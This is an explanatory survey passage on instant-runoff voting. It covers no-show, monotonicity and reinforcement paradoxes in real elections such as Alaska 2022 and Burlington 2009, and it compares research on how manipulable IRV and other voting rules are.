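McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, use a different name when the voters are hypothetical. An election has a "negative participation paradox" if adding identical ballots that rank a losing candidate last would make that candidate win. They reserve "no-show paradox" for cases where people who did vote would have gained by staying at home. By these definitions, District 7 has a negative participation paradox but not a no-show paradox. It would have had a no-show paradox if the 798 voters had really turned out.

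District 7 also fails monotonicity. As described earlier, Engardio would have won by six votes if 800 voters who ranked him first and Nguyen second had swapped the two names. In that hypothetical election, the same 800 voters could make Engardio lose by moving him from second place to first.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska's special election for the US House on August 16, 2022 produced a no-show paradox. It was the state's first election under IRV and drew about 190,000 voters, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026). *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* examines two changes of 6,000 ballots each. Its ballot table matches the official totals, so the figures below differ by a few votes from those given earlier.

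| Ballots | Peltola | Palin | Begich | Last round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| As cast | 75,799 | 58,973 | 53,810 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |
| 6,000 voters who ranked Palin, Begich, Peltola stay at home | 75,799 | 52,973 | 53,810 | Begich 81,859, Peltola 79,451 |
| 6,000 voters who ranked only Palin now rank Peltola first and Palin second | 81,799 | 52,973 | 53,810 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 85,451 |

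In the second row, Begich wins instead of Peltola because 6,000 people who liked Peltola least do not vote. The third row is a monotonicity failure because Peltola loses after winning over 6,000 of Palin's supporters.

Each change works only within a limited range. Palin led Begich by 5,163 first choices, and Begich led Peltola by 8,408 votes head to head. Begich would have won if between 5,164 and 8,407 of the 34,049 people who ranked Palin, Begich and Peltola in that order had abstained, which is between 15 and 25 percent of them. If all of them had abstained, Peltola would still have won.

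By the same figures, Peltola would have lost without those 6,000 voters. She could then have won with 2,409 more first-choice votes, or with only 838 more votes for Palin.

In a similar election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, in 2009, Bob Kiss won although Andy Montroll would have beaten him head to head. With three candidates left, Kurt Wright had 3,297 votes, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. At least 744 of Wright's supporters would have had to stay home for Montroll to outlast Wright. But Montroll led Kiss by only 590 votes head to head, so if those 744 preferred Montroll to Kiss, Kiss would still have won without them. No group of Wright supporters with that preference could therefore have gained by abstaining.

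The Burlington election failed monotonicity. Graham-Squire and McCune move Kiss to first place on 750 of Wright's ballots, of which 450 ranked only Wright and 300 already ranked Kiss second. This eliminates Wright, and Montroll then beats Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927. The 300 voters already preferred Kiss to Montroll, so Kiss gains only 450 votes against Montroll, too few to close the original gap of 590.

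### How often elections fail

Researchers have searched several collections of real ballots for these failures. In an upward monotonicity failure, raising the winner on some ballots makes the winner lose, and in a downward failure, lowering a loser on some ballots makes that loser win.

| Failure | Elections searched | Elections found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Upward monotonicity | 182 | 4 |
| Downward monotonicity | 182 | 3 |
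| No-show | 182 | 1 |
| Negative participation | 361 | 12 |
| Reinforcement, with any split of the voters | 416 | 103 |
| Reinforcement, with a split by precinct | 304 | 9 |
| Reinforcement, with a split by district | 84 | 1 |

The first three rows come from Graham-Squire and McCune's search of American elections from 2004 to 2022, with the totals that McCune and Wilson give for it. The one no-show paradox occurred in Alaska. The 182 elections include only those in which no candidate had a majority of first choices, since the others can't fail in these ways. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 other IRV elections had a majority winner, so including those would lower the rates. But their program can miss failures, so the counts are minimums.

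Negative participation is more common than the no-show paradox, partly because the researchers can invent as many new voters as they need. Earlier studies found only two no-show paradoxes in the same 361 elections. McCune and Wilson prove that, with three candidates, negative participation can occur only if the winner did not lead on first choices and the new ballots rank the weakest candidate first. In 26 of the elections, the eventual winner was not leading when three candidates remained, and 12 of those 26 showed negative participation.

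Their test for the paradox requires the leader's first choices to exceed the number of ballots that rank only the winner, plus twice the number that rank the winner first and the weakest candidate second. In District 7, the leader had 14,119 first choices, and the threshold was 1,894 + 2 × 5,708 = 13,310. The difference of 809 is also the gap between the lower and upper limits on the number of added ballots, 797 and 1,606. McCune and Wilson list 1,606 as a number that works, but adding that many ballots leaves Engardio and Nguyen tied.

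Even when an election has a negative participation paradox, helping the weakest candidate may not be the leader's best plan. The next table compares the two plans in three of the 12 elections.

| Election | Leader on first choices | Votes needed for the weakest candidate | Votes needed for the leader |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | Engardio | 798 | 2,192 |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Arab | 80 | 20 |
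| Minneapolis Ward 8, 2023 | Stevenson | 2,924 | 39 |

In Ward 8, Soren Stevenson lost to Andrea Jenkins by 38 votes in the last round. Terry White had only 668 first choices with three candidates left, so it would have taken 2,924 new votes to keep White in longer than Jenkins. McCune and Wilson note that this example relies on "thousands of people who probably do not exist". The frequency of the paradox is therefore weak evidence of how often a campaign would save votes by helping a rival.

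The reinforcement figures depend even more on what counts as a failure. In *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, McCune and Wilson (2025) reduced each of 416 elections from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association to its last three candidates. They then used a set of inequalities to test whether the ballots could be divided into two parts so that a losing candidate would win both, and found that this was possible in 103 elections (24.8 percent).

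Many of these divisions would be meaningless to a voter. The 2023 race in Minneapolis Ward 7 qualifies even though its winner also led on first choices and would have beaten both rivals head to head. When McCune and Wilson allowed only divisions along precinct boundaries, the rate fell to 3 percent. Earlier studies merged pairs of randomly generated elections, and one of those studies found a failure about 0.02 percent of the time.

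A few of the precinct results are hard to dismiss, though. In a 2022 race for Oakland's school board, Nick Resnick won both the two northernmost precincts of District 4 and the rest of the district, but lost the election. Resnick could also have won if any one of three particular precincts had not voted, including precincts that Resnick carried. In Alaska, there are hundreds of ways to divide the state's House districts in two so that Begich wins both halves, though none is a clean split between north and south.

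Reinforcement failures also affect how officials run a count. Under plurality, officials can add up each candidate's totals from the precincts. Under IRV, they can't work out the overall winner from the precinct winners, so they have to combine the full rankings.

### Would another rule avoid the problem?

In Alaska and Burlington, IRV eliminated a candidate who would have beaten each of the others head to head. A rule that always elects such a candidate when there is one would prevent this, but Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every such rule also violates participation once there are at least four candidates and 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues lowered the threshold to 12 voters using a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The threshold can't go lower for four candidates, because the solver also found a rule that always elects the head-to-head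 winner and satisfies participation with up to 11 voters.

The maximin rule shows how the conflict arises. It elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. Take four candidates and six voters:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---:|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* |
| 1 | *d*, *c*, *a*, *b* |
| 2 | *b*, *d*, *c*, *a* |
| 2 | *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* |

No candidate beats all the others. The worst defeats of *a* and *d* are by 5 votes to 1, while those of *b* and *c* are by 4 to 2, so a tie-break has to choose between *b* and *c*. If it chooses *b*, suppose a seventh voter ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. Now *b* loses to *a* by 5 to 2, but *c*'s worst defeat is only 4 to 3, so *c* wins. The new voter prefers *b* to *c*, so voting gave them a worse result. If the tie-break chooses *c* instead, a new voter who ranks *d*, *c*, *b*, *a* changes the winner to *b*, so under either tie-break a new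 voter can get a worse result by voting.

Moulin showed that maximin satisfies participation when there are three candidates, as long as ties always go to the candidate who comes first in a fixed order. IRV fails participation with three candidates, as the 30-voter example shows.

The failures in Moulin's theorem also require an unusual electorate. If *b* beats everyone head to head and a group of new voters all prefer *b* to *a*, their votes increase *b*'s lead over *a*, so *a* can't become the head-to-head winner. A no-show paradox under these rules therefore requires that at least one of the two counts, with or without the new voters, has no head-to-head winner. *BallotRank* (2026) examined 538 American ranked-choice elections and found only two with no such winner. Replacing IRV with one of these rules would not remove the problem, but it would probably make it much rarer.

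Positional scoring rules satisfy participation with any number of candidates. These rules give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot and elect the candidate with the most points. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the others. The Borda count gives no points for last place and one more point for each place above it. A voter who prefers *b* to *a* never gives *a* more points than *b*, so turning out can't lift *a* past *b*.

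These rules also satisfy monotonicity. They satisfy reinforcement because a candidate with the most points in each of two groups has the most points in total. According to McCune and Wilson, H. Peyton Young proved that scoring rules are essentially the only reasonable rules that satisfy reinforcement. But because scoring rules satisfy participation, Moulin's theorem implies that they can't always elect a candidate who beats all the others head to head.

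Participation is a modest requirement, met whenever casting an honest ballot is never worse for a voter than not voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that hardly any rule meets the stronger requirement that an honest ballot is always the voter's best one.

### Rare cases and close races

Graham-Squire and McCune defend IRV on the grounds that these failures are rare and that voters could hardly exploit them. They call trying to do so an "absurd strategy". Alaska's voters had an unusually good chance to learn from a failure, because the same three main candidates ran again that November. Palin still finished about 5,000 first-choice votes ahead of Begich, so few Republicans seem to have changed their votes to help Begich, the stronger candidate. Peltola gained support and won. She would have beaten both opponents head to head, and none of the paradoxes occurred.

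Critics reply that a failure can change a result without anyone exploiting it. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) argues that endorsements, debates, negative advertising and scandals are more likely triggers than strategic voting. A candidate might win because they lost supporters during the campaign. Nobody could tell afterwards, because the final ballots don't record how people would have voted a month earlier. This answers the argument that voters are too poorly informed to cause a paradox, but it doesn't show that such cases are common.

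The estimate depends more on how close the elections are. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* attributes Alaska's failures to a close race with unusual politics. McCune and Wilson's 2024 paper reports that, with three candidates, a no-show paradox is possible only if the weakest has at least a sixth of the first choices. If every voter ranks all three, an upward monotonicity failure requires at least a quarter. Lopsided elections can't meet these conditions, so including them lowers the average without reducing the risk in a close three-way race.

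Mohsin (2026) gives the most alarming estimate in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*. The paper simulates voters and candidates arranged along a single line, such as left to right, with voters preferring nearer candidates. Under some simulation settings with eight to ten candidates, more than 95 percent of elections contained a group of voters who could have gained by staying home. Rules that always elect the candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head never produce this paradox in these elections.

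Some voters could have benefited from abstaining even without knowing how everyone else had voted. In simulations with five evenly spaced candidates, Mohsin tested groups of three identical voters whose favorite was second from the left and whose second choice was leftmost. Abstaining gave them a better result in 14.1 percent of the simulations and a worse one in 1.2 percent.

These figures can't be used as forecasts for a city or state. In the simulations with evenly spaced candidates, the races were close by design because each candidate had about the same number of first choices. The electorates must also have been small, since one of these voters abstaining changed the winner in about 6 percent of cases. The 95 percent figure includes every election in which a suitable group exists, however unlikely its members are to all stay home. Still, the simulations show that the risk grows with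 the number of serious candidates, and IRV's supporters often recommend it for crowded fields.

Graham-Squire and McCune accept that a single failure can matter a great deal. Burlington repealed IRV after the 2009 election, and Maine now uses IRV to award its presidential electoral votes.

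## How manipulable instant-runoff voting is compared with other rules

Palin's supporters could have elected Begich in August 2022 without anyone staying at home. If 2,582 of the 34,049 people who ranked Palin, Begich and Peltola in that order had put Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated with 56,391 votes to Begich's 56,392, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451. Those voters would have ranked Begich above their favourite to stop their last choice from winning. Under every reasonable voting rule, voters can sometimes benefit from misstating their preferences like this, but they can do so less often under IRV than under almost any other rule that researchers have tested.

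### When a false ranking pays

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no reasonable voting rule is entirely immune to manipulation. Their result applies to any rule that picks exactly one winner from the voters' rankings without a lottery, allows each of at least three candidates to win under some set of ballots, and has no dictator, meaning a voter whose favourite always wins. Under every such rule, there is some election in which a single voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking.

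The theorem needs each of these conditions, because voters can never gain by lying in a majority vote between two candidates, under a dictatorship, or in a lottery that draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice.

IRV meets all the conditions, and 11 voters are enough to show the problem.

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---:|---|
| 4 | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 2 | *b*, *c*, *a* |
| 1 | *b*, *a*, *c* |
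| 4 | *c*, *b*, *a* |

If everyone votes honestly, *b* has the fewest first choices and drops out, and *c* beats *a* by 6 to 5. If one of the first four voters ranks *b*, *a*, *c* instead, *a* is left with three first choices and drops out, and *b* beats *c* by 7 to 4. That voter gets their second choice, *b*, instead of their last, *c*.

The theorem concerns false rankings by people who are already voting, so it doesn't cover added honest ballots. A rule can avoid making voters worse off for turning out and still give them reasons to vote dishonestly. Under plurality, an honest vote never gives the voter a worse result than staying home, but voters whose favourite has no chance can often get a better result by voting for someone else.

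The theorem also does not show how often lying works. A rule counts as manipulable if lying helps a voter in even one possible election, so the theorem groups rules under which lying rarely works with rules under which it works in most elections.

### Measuring how often a group could gain

Researchers compare voting rules by their rate of coalitional manipulation, which is the share of elections that are manipulable. An election counts as manipulable if the voters who prefer some losing candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else votes as before. The group can be any size, and its members can cast different ballots. District 7 counts as manipulable because 800 of Engardio's supporters could have elected him by ranking Nguyen first.

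Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, measured how often IRV resists manipulation by groups of voters, using two collections of real preferences. One contains ballots from 162 political elections, and the other treats Netflix users' ratings as votes in 2,243 elections. IRV resisted manipulation in about 96 percent of cases in both. Earlier studies of real ballots, computer simulations and mathematical work on three-candidate elections also rank IRV among the most resistant rules.

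Many of the political ballots left some candidates unranked, and Durand completed them at random. In District 7, a quarter of the ballots in the final three-way count ranked only one of the three. Filling the gaps at random gives such voters preferences they may not have, which could make the measured rate too high or too low.

The rate is also a poor forecast of how people will vote, because a large group can rarely coordinate its ballots. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) recommends reading it as a measure of regret, showing how often some group of voters would see from the ballots afterwards that they could have got a better result.

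### Super Condorcet winners

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. Durand explains IRV's resistance with a stronger condition. A candidate *c* is a super Condorcet winner if, in every set of two or more candidates that includes *c*, the number of voters who rank *c* above the rest of the set is greater than

number of voters ÷ number of candidates in the set.

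With three candidates, *c* needs more than a third of the first choices and more than half the votes against each rival.

An example from Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, also has 11 voters.

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---:|---|
| 5 | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| 4 | *a*, *c*, *b* |
| 2 | *c*, *a*, *b* |

Here *a* has four of the 11 first choices, just over a third, and beats *b* by 6 to 5 and *c* by 9 to 2. That makes *a* a super Condorcet winner, even though *b* has more first choices. The five *b* voters want to eliminate *a* in the first round, so that *b* faces *c*. But *a*'s four votes leave only seven ballots for *b* and *c*. However the *b* voters divide theirs, either *b* or *c* has at most three votes and drops out before *a*.

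The same argument works for any number of candidates. Suppose a group tries to replace the winner *w* with *x*. All its members prefer *x* to *w*, so none of their honest ballots count for *w* while *x* is still in the count, and changing those ballots can't lower *w*'s total. A super Condorcet winner's total is always above the average for the remaining candidates, and a candidate above the average can't be last. So *w* can't be eliminated while *x* remains, and the attempt fails.

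In the earlier 11-voter example, *b* beat both rivals by 7 to 4 but had only three first choices, less than a third. That shortfall let *c* win and gave *a*'s supporters a reason to lie. Similarly, in District 7, Melgar beat both Engardio and Nguyen head to head, but her 11,652 votes were 557 short of a third of the ballots in the three-way count.

Super Condorcet winners turn out to be common in Durand's data.

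| | Netflix ratings | Political elections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sets of rankings tested, including randomly completed versions | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| IRV not manipulable | 95.87% | 96.30% |
| With a super Condorcet winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |

IRV can resist manipulation without a super Condorcet winner, but this seldom happens. There was a super Condorcet winner in 98 percent of the cases in which IRV resisted manipulation in the Netflix data, and in more than 99 percent of those in the political data.

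### The critical level of agreement

Durand also compares rules in a simple model of voters called the Perturbed Culture. Each voter has a probability θ of holding one particular ranking, which puts candidate 1 first, and otherwise holds a ranking drawn completely at random. The voters' rankings are therefore all random when θ is zero and identical when it is one.

Take four candidates and an agreement level of 10 percent. Candidate 1 has 32.5 percent of first choices, made up of the 10 percent who agree and a quarter of the other 90. Half of the random voters, or 45 percent of the electorate, prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1. If they all vote for candidate 2 under plurality, candidate 2 wins. This stops working at an agreement level of 20 percent, where candidate 1 has 40 percent of first choices and only 40 percent of voters prefer candidate 2. With *m* candidates, the critical level for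 plurality is

(*m* − 2) / (3*m* − 2).

In a large electorate, plurality is almost always manipulable below this level and almost never above it. The probability that it is manipulable approaches one or zero, respectively, exponentially fast as the number of voters grows.

A runoff between the top two candidates is harder to manipulate. Candidate 1 would win a runoff against anyone, so the group has to get both its own candidate and another rival ahead of candidate 1 in the first round. With four candidates, it can do this only if agreement is below about 5.9 percent.

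For IRV, the critical level is zero. At 10 percent agreement, candidate 1 has 32.5 percent of the vote against all three other candidates, 40 percent against any two of them and 55 percent against any one, which is always more than an equal share. Any agreement above zero also gives candidate 1 more than an equal share in each case, so in a large electorate candidate 1 is almost certain to be a super Condorcet winner.

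### Voters with nothing in common

When every ranking is random, no candidate has a built-in advantage and vote totals are nearly equal, which many researchers regard as a worst case. De Panafieu and colleagues prove that in large random electorates, IRV is almost always manipulable unless there is a super Condorcet winner. IRV's manipulation rate in these electorates is therefore approximately the probability that no such winner exists.

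| Candidates | IRV's manipulation rate in a large random electorate |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 16.9% |
| 4 | 34.7% |
| 5 | 49.9% |
| 8 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 88.0% |
| 14 | 96.2% |

The three-candidate figure can be worked out by hand. A given candidate has to beat three averages, a third of all first choices and half the votes against each rival. In a large random electorate, the candidate's surpluses over these averages follow a joint normal distribution. The correlation between the two head-to-head surpluses is 1/3, and each has a correlation of 1/√2 with the first-choice surplus. Multiplying the chance that all three are positive by three, for the three candidates, and subtracting the result from one gives

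1/4 − (3/4π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.169.

IRV's manipulability rate approaches 100 percent as the number of candidates grows, without reaching it. The top-two runoff has the same rate as IRV when there are three candidates but reaches 100 percent when there are four. Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush proved in 1996 that maximin, plurality and the Borda count also reach 100 percent. IRV is therefore more resistant than these rules in this setting, but a random electorate choosing among ten candidates would usually be manipulable under IRV too.

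These rates include manipulation by groups of any size. According to de Panafieu and colleagues, Lirong Xia showed in 2023 that if at most *B* voters can change their ballots, the probability of success is roughly proportional to *B*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. A group of fixed size therefore becomes less likely to change the result as the electorate grows.

### Critical levels for other rules

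In 2026, Durand extended the model to nearly all the standard rules that use rankings. The table shows the level of agreement above which each rule almost always resists manipulation in a large electorate. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner. Baldwin's rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round. Veto elects the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last.

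| Rule | Formula | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IRV | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-two runoff | (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3) | 0% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| Maximin | 1/7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Baldwin | (*m* − 2)/(4*m* − 5) | 14.3% | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| Plurality | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 14.3% | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Black | 1/4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Borda count | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 25.0% | 50.0% | 72.7% |
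| Veto | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Maximin is easier to manipulate than IRV because it counts lower choices from the start. Supporters of a rival, *x*, can rank the favourite, *w*, last, below a third candidate, *y*, so that *w* seems to lose badly to *y*. Only the voters who prefer *w* to both *x* and *y* then still support *w* against *y*. This group consists of the voters who agree and a third of the random voters, while half of the random voters prefer *x* to *w*. The two groups are equal in size when agreement is 1/7. This strategy fails under IRV because a ballot's lower choices don't count while a higher one is still in the race.

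The model predicts fairly well how the rules rank by manipulability in real data. With five candidates, the predicted and measured orders were close in both of Durand's collections, except for the Bucklin and Coombs rules. The model also predicts that the top-two runoff becomes more manipulable than maximin once there are more than nine candidates. In the Netflix data, this happened between seven and eight candidates. IRV's measured manipulability rate in that data stayed below 12 percent from three to 11 candidates.

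### The chance that one vote decides

Another way to judge a voting rule is by how often a single ballot changes the result. Baltz (2025), in *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election*, calculates the probability that casting a ballot, instead of abstaining, changes an IRV result. A vote is directly pivotal if ranking a candidate makes that candidate win, and indirectly pivotal if ranking one candidate makes another win. An indirectly pivotal vote is therefore an altruistic or harmful addition of a single ballot.

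Baltz illustrates this with invented totals for Alaska's 2022 candidates, who included the Libertarian Chris Bye. Suppose Bye loses all ties and Palin wins them.

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---:|---|
| 30,000 | Bye, Begich, Palin, Peltola |
| 30,000 | Begich, Bye, Palin, Peltola |
| 60,000 | Palin, Peltola, Begich, Bye |
| 120,000 | Peltola, Bye, Begich, Palin |

Bye ties with Begich for last place and drops out. Begich then ties with Palin at 60,000 and drops out too, and Palin wins a final tie with Peltola at 120,000 each. If one more voter ranks Bye, Begich and Palin, in that order, Begich drops out first and Bye rises to 60,001, one vote ahead of Palin. Palin drops out next, and all of Palin's ballots pass to Peltola, so the extra ballot elects the only candidate it doesn't rank.

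To find the overall probability, Baltz multiplies the chance of each elimination order by the chance of a tie, or a one-vote gap, at a point where it would change the winner. The formula treats the comparisons in different rounds as independent, although a candidate who leads in one round is more likely to lead in the next. Baltz accepts that this assumption is unrealistic but uses it to keep the formula manageable.

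Baltz's 2023 draft of the paper reports results for simulated electorates of 1,000 voters with three to five candidates. When half the voters shared one ranking, the total probability of a pivotal vote averaged about one in a million under IRV and one in ten million under plurality. When support was evenly spread, neither rule had a clearly higher total with four or five candidates. Baltz concludes that the two rules may offer similar opportunities to cast a pivotal vote. But each total adds up the probabilities for every possible ballot, and with five candidates IRV allows 120 full rankings while plurality allows five votes. Similar totals therefore don't mean that a particular ballot is equally likely to be pivotal under both rules.

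### How much strategy is worth to a voter

A voter whose ballot is likely to be decisive still has no reason to lie if the honest ranking is already the best one. In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki summarise a study that measures this incentive. They used the preferences of about 220,000 voters from 160 election surveys to calculate how much each voter could expect to gain by casting the best possible ballot instead of an honest one. They varied how accurately voters could predict the result and how many others were voting strategically.

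The average gain from voting strategically was about five times as large under plurality as under IRV when voters could predict the result fairly well and few others voted strategically. The difference was even larger when predictions were less accurate and more of the others voted strategically. But when predictions were accurate and everyone else voted honestly, a larger share of voters could gain under IRV than under plurality, though each gained less. A well-informed campaign might therefore find many supporters with a reason to misreport their preferences.

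In *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested in a laboratory whether voters who can't work out the best strategy will simply vote honestly, as supporters of IRV often argue. They gave participants preferences over three or four candidates, showed them the ballots of computerised voters and asked them to vote under IRV and under the Borda count. Participants found the best ballot less often under IRV, as those supporters would expect, but only a few of their IRV ballots were honest.

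Instead, many participants swapped their first and second choices. This lie helped the voter in the first 11-voter example, but participants often used it when it didn't help. They would have earned more under IRV by casting the same ballots they cast under Borda. The experiment suggests that complexity prevents successful manipulation more than it prevents attempts. However, the participants could see every other ballot, and real voters with less information might try to manipulate the result less often.

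### Where a low rate misleads

In Durand's model, any voters who agree all share one ranking, so in a large electorate the Condorcet winner also leads on first choices. The model leaves out elections like Alaska's or Burlington's, in which the Condorcet winner was the second choice of many voters but the first choice of too few. Durand reports that preliminary work with the Mallows model also gives IRV a critical level of zero, but that model too spreads voters around a single ranking.

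A different arrangement of voters gives nearly the opposite result. In some of Mohsin's left–right simulations, more than 95 percent of elections had a no-show paradox, meaning that a group of voters would have gained by staying at home. Under IRV, every such election is also open to coalitional manipulation. The group's members can all dishonestly rank first whoever would win in their absence, and extra first-choice votes never hurt that candidate.

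The real data are better evidence, but as with the paradoxes, one-sided contests lower the average manipulability. A candidate with a majority of first choices is always a super Condorcet winner.

A low rate of manipulation also doesn't mean that a result is hard to change by adding voters, so the studies don't show whether a turnout campaign could have changed it. A super Condorcet winner can have a tiny margin over the runner-up. In the second 11-voter example, no group can gain by misreporting, but two new voters who rank *b* first would make *b* beat *a* by 7 to 6.

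A dictatorship resists manipulation perfectly, so resistance alone doesn't make a rule good. IRV is manipulable at a low rate, but it sometimes fails to elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. If voters rank every candidate, these elections are always manipulable, because the majority who prefer the Condorcet winner to the IRV winner could change the result by all ranking the Condorcet winner first. IRV therefore can't fail to elect Condorcet winners more often than it is manipulable.

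Officials could avoid those failures by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and running an IRV count only if there isn't. Durand shows that a super Condorcet winner protects this rule as well, so the rule's critical level is also zero.

Under the new rule, however, voters can make their favourite lose by honestly ranking a second choice, which can't happen under IRV. In the first 11-voter example, the new rule elects *b*, who beats both rivals. If the four *c* voters had left *b* off their ballots, *a* would have beaten *b* by 4 to 3, no candidate would have beaten both rivals, and the IRV count would have elected *c*.
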